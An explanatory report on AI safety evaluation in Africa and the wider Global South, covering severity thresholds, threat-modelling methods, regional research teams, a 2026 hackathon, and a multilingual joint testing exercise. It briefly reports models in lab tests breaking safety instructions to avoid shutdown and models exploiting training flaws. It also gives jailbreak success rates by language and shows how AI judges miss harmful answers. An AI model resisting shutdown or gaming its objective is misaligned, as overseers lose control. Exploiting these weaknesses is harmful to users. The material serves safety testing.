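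Anthropic and OpenAI set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so a disaster could cost the country a full year's output without reaching either threshold. A threshold of 5% of GDP would be about $6.5 billion in Kenya and $40 million in São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. In the United Kingdom it would be about $180 billion, close to the companies' figure, so using a percentage would matter mainly for smaller economies. Laws in California and New York use a much lower threshold of about $1 billion, but even that exceeds São Tomé and Príncipe's GDP. Ireri and colleagues accept that the exact percentage is debatable.

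The amplification condition excludes disasters that AI makes only slightly worse and keeps the focus on existing dangers that AI could magnify. Ireri and colleagues concede that their framework can't account for entirely new kinds of harm.

### Estimating a risk with little data

Threat modelling means working out in advance how harm could happen, traditionally by asking what an intelligent and determined adversary would do. Evaluators have few past AI disasters to learn from, so Ireri and colleagues recommend methods that draw on other evidence, and match each method to a condition common in African countries.

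| Local condition | Suggested method | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Little money or staff | Reference class forecasting, with scenario planning | Look up how similar past events turned out, such as health emergencies, and adjust for what AI changes |
| Few people online | Scenario planning | Imagine several plausible futures, including ones where AI-written falsehoods reach people by radio or text message |
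| Few AI specialists | Structured expert elicitation | Combine probability estimates from AI specialists and local experts |
| Weak state capacity | System-theoretic process analysis | Map the people, sensors and rules that should keep a system under control, and look for ways they could fail |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods and include local grievances, factions and outside support for armed groups |

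In expert elicitation, evaluators give more weight to estimates from people who did well on test questions with known answers. The result still depends on who counts as an expert, so Ireri and colleagues divide the questions. AI specialists, who may be abroad, estimate how a model's abilities will change. African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate what would follow locally, such as how many people might try to misuse the model and how skilled they would be.

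Process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control. For example, a slow internet connection may prevent a human supervisor from stopping an AI agent, or a power cut may disable a warning system. Ireri and colleagues conclude that relying on human intervention is often unsafe where resources are short, and they prefer designs that fail safely. The tool in Clinic B could withhold dose instructions until someone had confirmed them.

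These pairings don't always work. Process analysis takes a lot of resources and an analyst who knows the system well, and a country with a weak state may have neither. Ireri and colleagues also advise evaluators to start with cheap desk research and look more closely only at risks that could cross the severity threshold, which is more realistic for most institutions.

### Argument and evidence

Ireri and colleagues mainly argue that tests designed in Western settings miss some routes to severe harm in Africa. They call this the portability gap and trace it to two mistakes that earlier researchers had identified. One is testing a model's outputs without the social and technical system around it, and the other is assuming that a result from one setting holds in another.

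Their figures on electricity and health workers show that conditions differ. They offer less evidence for their claim about tests, because they don't survey existing evaluations to see how many include African conditions. They also report no experiment in which a model passed a standard evaluation and then failed dangerously under those conditions. They therefore rely on reasoning and on analogies like the malaria programme to argue that different conditions could lead to severe harm. Other researchers have measured weaker safeguards in some languages, and the Tigrinya errors are real, but neither finding involves harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

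However, the United Nations panel cites studies in Kenya that found better outcomes when AI supported clinical work in English, so a setting with few resources doesn't by itself make a tool dangerous. To test the portability claim directly, evaluators could give one model the same tasks with and without local conditions, such as power cuts, mixed languages and overworked staff, and compare the failures. They would have to work fast, since Ireri and colleagues warn that a highly localised evaluation may arrive too late to affect the decision to deploy.

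### An African risk profile

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes many harms that would fall below Ireri and colleagues' thresholds. It groups these harms as malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, following the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement about Africa's needs is not fully independent.

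Segun and colleagues list election interference, surveillance, fraud, terrorism and the online abuse of women as malicious uses of AI. The evidence varies in strength. OpenAI documented an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election with comments and articles written by ChatGPT, and banned the accounts behind it. Segun and colleagues write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray War, but the BBC report they cite is about Facebook's algorithms. An algorithm that spreads hate speech written by people needs a different test from a model that writes it.

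Local conditions change how criminals can use AI for fraud. In Ghana, criminals use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. The United Nations panel says an AI scam in East Africa might combine mobile money with local languages. A safety test that only checks whether a model will write fake bank emails in English would miss both kinds of scam.

Some AI systems malfunction because they don't suit the conditions in which they are used. Power cuts can stop a diagnostic tool mid-task. Credit-scoring software can shut out people who earn their living in the informal economy because it doesn't account for how they trade and borrow.

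Systemic risks include job losses and pollution from discarded hardware. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. Segun and colleagues fear that automation will let firms in rich countries move that work back to their own countries. In Latin America, by contrast, the United Nations panel cites evidence that exposure to generative AI is concentrated among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. The panel warns that most research on AI and work covers rich countries and may not apply in the countries where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

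Segun and colleagues also report that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries published by the lead authors' organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance. A country counted as active if there was evidence of government frameworks, government actions or initiatives by non-state actors. Only Kenya had evidence of all three.

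This is a low bar, because a country could meet it through the work of a university or charity alone, so some of the 11 governments may have done nothing themselves. The evidence for Kenya includes a digital masterplan that mostly calls for a future AI plan. The count of 11 could also be too low, since the researchers may have missed activity in the other 30 countries, and the index left out some African states altogether. The count also doesn't measure whether a regulator has the staff to enforce a rule.

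### Risks that depend little on place

Some risks arise in much the same way everywhere. Ireri and colleagues looked for a specifically African route to misalignment, in which a model fails to follow human intentions, and didn't find one. They considered the mathematics of training, the design of models, and the data and preferences that define a good answer. The mathematics and designs are the same worldwide, so a model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its training objective will do so wherever it is used. Data differ from place to place, but they argue that African data fall within the general range of human behaviour, so unfamiliar inputs from Africa would expose a weakness the model already had.

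That argument shows that this type of failure is universal, but it could still be much more frequent in some places. Ireri and colleagues accept this and note that languages with little digital text may trigger failures that stay hidden elsewhere. Local testing might then be the only way to find them.

A dangerous model escaping human control is the clearest example of a risk that depends little on place. The United Nations panel reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems don't yet exist, and that models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Whether a model would do this outside a test depends mostly on how its developer trained and secured it. A Ghanaian evaluator can help test for it just as well as a British one, but knowing Ghana gives no particular advantage.

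The consequences depend more on location. Ireri and colleagues expect that if a misaligned model helped someone make a toxic agent, the damage would be worse where public health services are already under strain. A health ministry could therefore rely on a sound foreign test of whether a model resists shutdown, but it would still need its own estimate of how many poisoned patients its hospitals could treat.

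## Forming regional and cross-border teams

Designers who know which local facts matter still need people who can supply and use them. Testing a medical chatbot in Hausa requires at least a Hausa speaker, a clinician and someone who can run experiments on a language model. Few institutions employ all three, but organisers can look for the missing team members in their own country, in neighbouring countries or on another continent.

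### National, regional and cross-regional teams

Members of a national team share a legal system and usually a working language, and they can meet cheaply. Such a team suits a problem confined to one country, such as whether a chatbot gives correct advice about Kenyan land law. A regional team has members from neighbouring countries, while a cross-regional team might include people from Kenya, India and Brazil.

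Many seemingly international projects are collections of national ones. In July 2026, researchers from Ghana, India, Canada and Argentina presented four projects together in Geneva, according to Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI for the Global Majority teams present their research* (2026). One covered AI governance in India's financial sector, and another covered cooperative AI development in Argentina. The researchers could compare findings there, but that takes far less collaboration than designing a single test together.

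### Reasons to cross a border

AI safety specialists are scarce in most Global South countries. The Global South AI Safety Hackathon, a weekend research competition in June 2026, drew 65 people in Mexico, none of whom had published or done research in the field (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026, *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*). *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Jose Gelves, 2026) reports that Colombia's best technical safety researchers are few and mostly live abroad. If Colombia has one person who can test AI agents and Peru has one who knows how governments buy software, a joint team has both skills.

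Countries can also share a language or a legal tradition, so being neighbours is only a rough guide to who belongs on a team. A Spanish-language test could serve Mexico, Colombia and Argentina with some changes of vocabulary. Most Latin American countries also have civil-law systems, which rest on written codes, while Kenya and India inherited English common law, in which past court decisions bind later ones. One Mexican hackathon team worked on reducing invented legal answers in civil-law countries, and its tool should be more useful in Colombia than in Kenya. A Kenyan team working on the same problem might do better with an Indian partner than with one from neighbouring Ethiopia, whose law rests largely on codes.

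Partners abroad can also stop a team from mistaking a national quirk for a general problem. Another Mexican team tested whether regional slang makes models' safeguards fail. If it does, the team can't tell on its own whether the cause is Mexican slang, Spanish slang or informal language of any kind. A Colombian partner could separate the first two explanations, and a Kenyan who speaks Sheng, a Nairobi slang, could check the third. Each partner is useful because their country differs in a known way, so the team may learn more from two countries chosen for such differences than from six chosen for geographic coverage.

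The last reason is bargaining power. A company can easily ignore a complaint about its model from Bolivia, but the same complaint from a dozen countries, backed by comparable evidence, is harder to ignore. This works only when the countries want the same thing, and Global South governments often want different things.

### What it costs

Every extra country adds relationships to manage. Two national groups form one pair, but five form ten, and each pair has to agree on definitions, translations and rules for handling data. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) cites earlier work in which too much diversity harmed scientific teams by making coordination harder and causing disagreements, especially when members came from different disciplines. AI safety teams that include clinicians, lawyers and engineers are exposed to both problems.

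Larger countries can also dominate. In Gelves' list of hackathon projects by city, South Africa produced 23 of the 32 projects from African hubs (72%), and India produced 35 of the 52 from hubs in Asia and the Pacific (67%). The African hubs were only in South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, so a track meant for the whole continent had no hub in West or North Africa. Remote teams may have filled some of the gap.

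All four of those African countries use English in official business. A team that works in English can recruit across continents, but it tends to recruit people with an English-language education, who may be the least likely to notice problems that affect everyone else. The Mexican hubs worked mainly in Spanish, with English support, and AI Safety México and colleagues believe this removed a barrier. They had no English-only hub to compare with, but the claim is plausible for an event aimed at beginners. Latin America has an advantage because a team from Mexico, Colombia and Argentina can work in its members' first language, while a team from Senegal, Ethiopia and Mozambique usually can't.

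Experts who live abroad can help a team, but remote help may not be enough. Bogotá's strongest technical mentors joined online, one of them from Google, and teams there told Gelves that they needed more technical help in person. Emigrants may also have lost touch with the clinics or courts that a test is meant to represent. A team could consult them on methods and rely on residents for facts about current conditions.

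### Does diversity beat ability?

Advocates of mixed teams often cite a mathematical result. Hong and Page (2004) set out conditions under which a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individuals, in a paper titled *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The problem solvers in the paper are simple search procedures on a computer.

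In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and solvers search for a high value. Each solver has three step lengths, for example 1, 4 and 11. It looks that many points ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps reaches one. In a group, the first solver searches until it gets stuck, the second continues from there, and they take turns until nobody can improve.

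In one typical run with steps of up to 12, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 when working alone, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. Over 50 runs, the random ten working as a group scored 94.5, and the best ten scored 92.6. The best solvers tended to resemble each other, so they got stuck in the same places. In groups of 20, the random group's lead shrank from about 2 points to 0.9 because the top 20 were more varied than the top ten.

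Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has four main conditions:

- **Competence.** No solver ever ends with a worse answer than it started with.
- **Difficulty.** No solver working alone always finds the best answer.
- **Variety.** Wherever the search gets stuck short of the best answer, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- **A single best solver.** One solver has a higher average score than every other.

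Under these conditions, with probability one, there is some group size at which randomly drawn solvers do better than the same number of top performers picked from a larger draw. The model also assumes that everybody agrees which answers are better. That is roughly true when a team looks for prompts that make an AI model give bomb-making instructions, but not when it drafts a rule on political speech, since members from two countries may want different things from the rule.

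*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) criticizes both the theorem and the simulation. Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, showed that the theorem is false as stated, because the variety condition does not guarantee an improvement when two answers have equal value. She argued that the theorem is trivial once this is corrected.

She explains why with a die whose six faces each represent a solver, with solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best answer. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50 solvers, they will almost certainly all be copies of solver 1, which get stuck wherever solver 1 does. The first group wins only because the second consists of clones. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, and real people would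 divide up the work.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends this criticism and argues that the proof's probability theory complicates a simple fact and has little to do with diversity.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. The groups she built to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median random group. This is strong evidence against the measure but weaker evidence against diversity itself, because the measure counts a solver that uses the steps 5, 6, 9 as completely different from one that uses 9, 5, 6, although both look the same distances ahead.

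Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, found evidence for each side. In their replication, random groups of nine beat the best nine in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But the solvers that did best on one random circle usually had no advantage on another, so Grim and colleagues thought it misleading to call them experts. They then made the circle smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and a method that worked well on one circle tended to work on others. On these circles, the group of best solvers beat random groups, but random groups did better again when the pool of possible step lengths grew. When all members searched at once and the group adopted the best result, groups that mixed experts with random solvers did particularly well.

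Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. An organiser therefore can't use these models to decide whether a Kenyan test needs a third Kenyan engineer or a first Brazilian one. Their mechanism is still a sensible warning for people who test safeguards, because testers with the same training may all try the same attacks.

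Nationality is a poor measure of that kind of variety. Hong and Page distinguished identity diversity from functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. They also warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. Engineers from Lagos, Delhi and São Paulo who took the same online course may think more alike than an engineer and a nurse who both live in Lagos. An organiser who wants varied methods should therefore ask every applicant how they would approach the problem.

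### Studies of real research teams

Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa (2026), in *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, analysed 139,560 papers in six fields, including about 32,700 on AI. They recorded where authors worked and used a language model to infer each author's region of origin from their name. In AI, teams that were both international and mixed in origin were 1.96 times as likely to write a paper in the most-cited 10% as teams from a single institution and a single region. The ratio was still about two after adjusting for team size. Teams of mixed origin within a single institution were 1.24 times as likely.

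More citations don't necessarily mean better work. Authors in several countries have more colleagues who might read and cite their paper, and Mejia and colleagues think their results are consistent with this explanation. They also didn't adjust for funding, prestige or seniority, and a well-funded laboratory can more easily attract both foreign partners and citations. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), which controlled for team size and reputation, found that international collaboration was associated with fewer citations.

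An analysis of papers from 2005 found that international collaboration didn't necessarily make work more novel, and suggested that communication barriers were one reason (summarised in *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers*, 2026). During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, teams with more first-time collaborators wrote more novel papers.

Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 scientific working groups. The more diverse groups produced more papers and citations, apparently because they drew on a wider range of disciplines. But the same factors were associated with lower satisfaction among members, which matters for a group meant to last for years.

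None of these studies measured whether a team's work suited the place it was meant for. A paper on triage software, for example, can be cited hundreds of times even if the software never helps a clinic.

### The Global South AI Safety Hackathon

Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety research competitions, held the hackathon from 19 to 21 June 2026 with local groups in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported it. People could take part at 17 physical hubs or online. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and submitted 216 reports.

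Each region had its own track. *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, AI Safety South Africa's page for the Johannesburg hub, asked for policies or technical measures against the harms most likely to arise where Africans use AI. *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Apart Research's page for Florianópolis in Brazil, asked for technical evaluations, work on fairness between languages, or analysis of regulation in Latin America.

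AI Safety México mapped existing work in Mexico and found that most of it was on AI security and governance. It then met organisers from Latin America's other hubs, and they agreed on four shared tracks: AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI and AI governance. These headings are broad and not specific to the region, and Gelves lists the same four for the hackathon as a whole. Each track also had narrower topics, which left more room for local priorities. Gelves proposed one on lethal autonomous weapons, and a winning team from Bogotá compiled a dataset of attacks in which Colombian armed groups used modified commercial drones.

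The teams that Gelves and AI Safety México describe were mostly national, although the hackathon was organised regionally. Colombians worked with Colombians in Bogotá, and most of the Mexican participants came from two universities. The hackathon is therefore better evidence about coordinating national teams than about how well people from several countries work together.

Bogotá received 179 applications for about 40 places. Gelves asked every applicant which specific problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and gave priority to people who already knew something about AI safety. About 60 received an offer, 33 came on the Friday and 25 of those submitted a report. Gelves now recommends accepting 50% more people than there are places, but at Bogotá's attendance rate of 55%, filling 40 places would have taken about 73 offers, over 80% more. A national election that Sunday probably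 lowered attendance, and one accepted applicant had to work at the polls. Gelves also writes that applicants' answers to the question predict the quality of their reports better than credentials do, but nobody can check this without seeing what the rejected applicants would have written.

Several things went wrong in Bogotá:

- **Internet.** The connection at the rented house was unreliable, so participants used their own mobile data.
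- **Computing credits.** The hub had none, and participants paid for their own computing. Elsewhere, the page for the Da Nang hub in Vietnam, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, promised credits to participants.
- **Mentors.** Experts on governance were in the house, but the strongest technical mentors were only online.
- **Team formation.** Gelves hadn't published a list of participants and their interests, so people struggled to find partners. One of the strongest participants left, partly for that reason.

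Most of these problems are easy to fix, and a shared organiser could fix some of them for every hub at once, for example by negotiating computing credits. In Mexico, a three-hour rehearsal on the first day showed that many participants expected to build a product, early enough for mentors to steer them towards research.

### What the hackathon cost

| | Bogotá | Mexico (two hubs and online) |
|---|---|---|
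| Participants | 33 | 65 |
| Reports | 11 | 19 |
| Cash cost | $3,430 | about $2,300 |
| Cost per participant | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per report | about $310 | about $120 |

Free venues from universities and a state government helped keep Mexico's costs down, but they explain only part of the difference. Bogotá spent $528 on its house, or $16 a person. Its food cost $48 a person, more than Mexico spent per person on everything, partly because Gelves had paid in advance for 40 people.

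Both totals leave out the organisers' unpaid work and Apart Research's central spending on prizes, judging and the online platform. Gelves considers organisers' time a tighter constraint than money or talent. To illustrate with invented figures, 150 hours of Gelves' time at $10 an hour would raise Bogotá's cost to about $149 a person. Mexico had six organisers and took three months to prepare, compared with Gelves' six weeks, so it may have needed more labour despite its low cash cost. The figures do show that a group with a few thousand dollars can run such an event if someone else pays the central costs and volunteers do the organising.

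### What the prizes can and can't show

Teams in Bogotá produced 11 of the 216 projects (5%) and received 4 of the 13 recognitions (31%), two of them winning places and two honourable mentions. These shares are not directly comparable, because Apart Research had divided the six winning places between regions and Bogotá's teams competed for only three of them.

| Region | Projects from hub cities | Winning places | Projects per place | Projects in the overall top 20% |
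|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 45 | 3 | 15 | 14 (31%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 52 | 2 | 26 | 10 (19%) |
| Africa | 32 | 1 | 32 | 6 (19%) |

These counts are only a rough guide to the odds because they come from Gelves' city list and leave out 87 projects from elsewhere. By these counts, a Latin American project had about twice an African project's chance of winning. If the judges had drawn three winners at random from the 45 Latin American projects, Bogotá would have won at least two about one time in seven. Its real chance was lower because remote teams also competed, and one from Cali, also in Colombia, won the third place.

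The overall scores are harder to attribute to luck. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects were in the top 20%, compared with about two for an average hub of that size. But Bogotá chose its participants from a large pool, and that alone could explain the result. Electric Sheep and Apart Research's page for Bengaluru, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, promised judges from each team's own region, so a generous panel could also have raised a whole region's scores.

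Mexico did worse than average. Of its 19 projects, one reached the top 20% and four reached the top half. An average group of that size would have had about four in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half. AI Safety México fairly calls the result notable for people without research experience, but the result doesn't support the organisers' view that experience mattered less than they had expected.

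Physical hubs didn't clearly improve a project's chance of recognition. The 17 hub cities produced about 60% of all projects and 54% of the recognitions (7 of 13). Four of the six winners came from outside those cities.

The surveys are even less informative about quality. All 16 people who answered Apart Research's survey in Bogotá were satisfied, and 14 were trying to move into AI safety work. Fewer than half of those who came on the Friday answered, and people who left early were probably the least likely to respond. Gelves advises readers to treat the career answers with caution.

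The hackathon shows that many people in these countries want to do this work and that beginners can produce a report that judges respect. It couldn't show that regional teams produce better solutions, even with perfect surveys and fair prizes. Every entrant was competing in a Global South event, so there was no comparison with teams from London or San Francisco working on the same problems. The judges scored reports written in a weekend, and no clinic, court or regulator had tried the proposals.

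### Networks that last

A hackathon team can break up when the event ends, before anyone has checked its findings. AI Safety México and Gelves both judge a hackathon mainly by what happens afterwards. One Mexican project on AI regulation went on to Apart Research's fellowship programme, and Gelves was discussing a research group on AI control with one of the speakers. But Gelves has a full-time job, and evenings and weekends are not enough to keep such a group going.

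Masakhane is a community of researchers who work together on language technology for African languages. Teams can build on its earlier work, so one that needs data in Yoruba doesn't have to start from nothing. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, however, and the Masakhane African Language Hub is working on 50, or about 2.5% of them, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Chenai Chair, who directs the hub, warned that a farming app with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. A weekend team is unlikely to discover a risk like that unless one of its members already knows the place well.

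AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works with officials and researchers in several Asian countries, organises by region. This helps it train civil servants, who face similar decisions under different laws, but it can't rely on a common language as a Latin American group can.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is cross-regional. Its founders launched it on 20 February 2026 at the New Delhi summit. They are Digital Futures Lab and a responsible AI centre at the Indian university IIT Madras, together with the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. The network plans five projects for its first year:

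- tests of how models perform in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI health tools help clinicians

Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many Global South countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon, and that civil society groups can fill part of the gap. The network intends to pool its members' skills and argue jointly for their concerns in international forums. Its work on government purchasing could give it the most leverage, because a company can ignore a research report but would lose a sale if a ministry refused to buy a system that failed a test. But the projects were still plans at the launch, and the network cannot make ministries use its guidance.

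There may already be too many networks. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said others were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Their memberships also overlap. The Global Center on AI Governance, for example, helped found the Global South network and is a partner in the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which receives British and Canadian government funding. Shared members make it easier to exchange findings, but each new network takes more hours from the same few specialists. Ravindran suggested that networks concentrate on problems that need collaboration across borders. By that standard, comparing how one model fails in Hausa, Hindi and Portuguese is a good use of a cross-regional network, while checking its advice on Kenyan land law is better left to Kenyans.

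## Building safety tests with local experts

A safety test for a chatbot consists of prompts, the model's answers and a verdict on each answer. Local experts can help with all three.

The network of AI safety institutes used local experts in a joint testing exercise in early 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members, including Singapore, Canada and Kenya, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Anyone can download the weights of both models. The institutes mainly wanted to develop a common method, so they called their results indicative.

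### Choosing the harms

The institutes tested five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. They took 699 prompts from existing collections by the industry consortium MLCommons, by Meta and by a Japanese research institute.

Designing a safety test for a particular country can lead to different categories. The benchmark IndoSafety has seven that are specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretations of Pancasila, the state philosophy. According to Mustafa and Wu's (2026) review of 37 benchmarks, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, none of the seven is in the widely used MLCommons and Llama Guard lists.

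Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that automation won't fill such gaps. A program that generates thousands of attacks can search a list of harms faster than people can, but it won't detect that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this to cryptography, where researchers concentrated on the mathematics until a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and the exploitation of human procedures. The newcomers who widened cryptography's list of attacks had different training but were not necessarily from different countries.

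Interviews can also reveal harms that designers hadn't thought of. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) worked with two African organisations to interview 410 people by phone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Moderators asked each person, in a language they preferred, for 10 to 15 common stereotypes. The resulting dataset has 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 other languages. Of these, 128 concern witchcraft, black magic or rituals, and they mostly target ethnic groups such as the Ewe in Ghana and the Kamba in Kenya. An earlier multilingual dataset covered Swahili, but SAFARI's Swahili part shares only four identity terms with it and adds 168.

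### Writing prompts or translating them

Only 8 of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed consist entirely of material that originated in the language tested. Most of the others combine such material with translated or AI-generated text. Translation is cheap and lets evaluators put the same question to a model in every language.

Writing or adapting prompts by hand costs more, though the amounts are modest for a government. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour for adapting one benchmark's prompts to 28 languages. If a writer produced six prompts an hour, a set as large as the institutes' would cost about $2,200 to $6,300 per language, excluding the cost of judging the answers.

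Local reviewers in the joint exercise found several ways in which translation had changed the test:

- **Meaning.** A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent and changed the model's response.
- **Names.** The rules told translators to leave proper names as they were. English names in a Farsi sentence mix two scripts that run in opposite directions, which can confuse a model.
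- **Accumulated errors.** Some Telugu prompts were translations of English translations from Japanese, so any mistake in the first step carried over to the second.
- **Law.** One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright expired in 2016.

Poor translation can also make a model look safer than it is. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that human translation raised the rate of harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30% compared with machine translation.

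Even an accurate translation may not match the way people type. The Canadian team translated into formal Farsi, although Farsi speakers might well use the very different informal language with a chatbot. In Indonesia, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or Javanese. Mustafa and Wu judged that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review covered only standard written language. Their scores are approximate, since a second reviewer gave exactly the same score in only about half the cases checked.

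Fluent speakers of a local language may still have trouble writing it. Many of SAFARI's moderators couldn't write their languages well enough, and ordinary keyboards lack some of the characters. Except in Swahili, they took notes in English, which professional linguists then translated back into the local languages. The moderators observed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English, so the notes may have lost some of the original offensiveness before the linguists translated them.

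Mustafa and Wu conclude that locally written tests consistently expose weaknesses that translated ones miss. One of their examples is FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built partly around Chinese values, on which ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language benchmarks. But FLAMES also used harder, more adversarial prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from its cultural content. A cleaner experiment would give translators and local writers the same list of harms, then test both sets of prompts on one model with the same judges.

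Another reason to expect translated tests to be too easy is that they resemble the data used to train safety filters. Many systems use a separate filter, or guard model, to catch harmful messages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual training data for these filters comes largely from machine translations of English.

Evaluators can combine methods by translating a common core of prompts, which allows comparison between languages, and having local writers add a second set, with results reported separately. Local writers should also supply harmless prompts, because filters can be too strict. One type of filter, which blocks statistically unusual text, stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure this kind of error.

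### What the joint exercise found

Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models, and each participating institute judged the answers in one to three languages. The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that human annotators considered safe and relevant. Vij and colleagues call the models A and B without saying which is which. Model A averaged 85.1% and stayed above 80% in every language, while Model B averaged 73.7% and stayed above 60%. Rates were mostly somewhat lower in other languages than in English, with gaps of up to roughly 10 to 15%.

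The language teams reported their results in different ways, so a simple ranking would be misleading. The last column shows how often an AI judge disagreed with the human annotators.

| Language | Acceptability, or comparison with English | AI judge's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | About as many unacceptable answers as in English; no jailbreak prompts | 5% or less |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable where the English one was acceptable; no jailbreak prompts | 8.9% |
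| French | Above 90% acceptable except on jailbreaks; about 1 point from English overall | 8.3% |
| Japanese | 80% and 93% acceptable on the MLCommons prompts; jailbreaks succeeded 64% and 33% of the time, against 26% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Kiswahili | The two models differed by up to 31 points | 5% or less |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Malay | Generally weaker safeguards than in English | 5% or less |
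| Mandarin Chinese | 65% and 67% acceptable on jailbreaks | 10.6% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent; one model answered over 75% of prompts in English | 15.0% |

Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Cantonese and Farsi look better partly because their teams translated only some of the prompts and left this category out. The pattern also doesn't match the amount of digital text in each language, since Japanese has plenty. On privacy, English scored lower than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B.

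A model that doesn't understand a request can pass a safety test by accident. The Telugu annotator marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. In French, a model asked to decode a forbidden question decoded it into a different one, which counted as acceptable. Gaikwad found the same problem in Yoruba, where a model that readily reproduced English song lyrics didn't violate copyright because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. An evaluator who doesn't read the language would record all of these as good behaviour. These responses should get their own label, because the apparent safety may disappear once the model gets better at the language.

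Annotators also noticed harms that pass-or-fail marks don't capture. When a prompt proposed denying girls an education, the model condemned the idea in English but only mildly disagreed in Farsi, and both answers passed. In another case, the model refused in both languages to reveal defence secrets, but its Farsi answer, which the AI judge accepted, also recommended sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers.

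### Judging the answers

Human judging is slow, so evaluators increasingly use another AI model as the judge. In the joint exercise, the AI judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. It also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start. In one case, it accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version in which the hero had an Afghan name.

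An overall disagreement rate can hide how often such a judge misses unacceptable answers. The Japanese team published full counts for 800 answers to the MLCommons prompts. The AI judge's verdict on whether an answer was acceptable matched the human verdict 741 times, or about 93%. But it accepted 59 of the 111 answers that humans had found unacceptable. Its agreement rate was high because most answers were acceptable and it accepted nearly everything. Evaluators should report what share of the unacceptable answers a judge catches, which they can only know if native speakers have read the answers it accepted.

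The Japanese annotators' verdicts weren't fully independent of the AI judge's. The annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the AI judge had decided, which may have made them agree with the judge more often.

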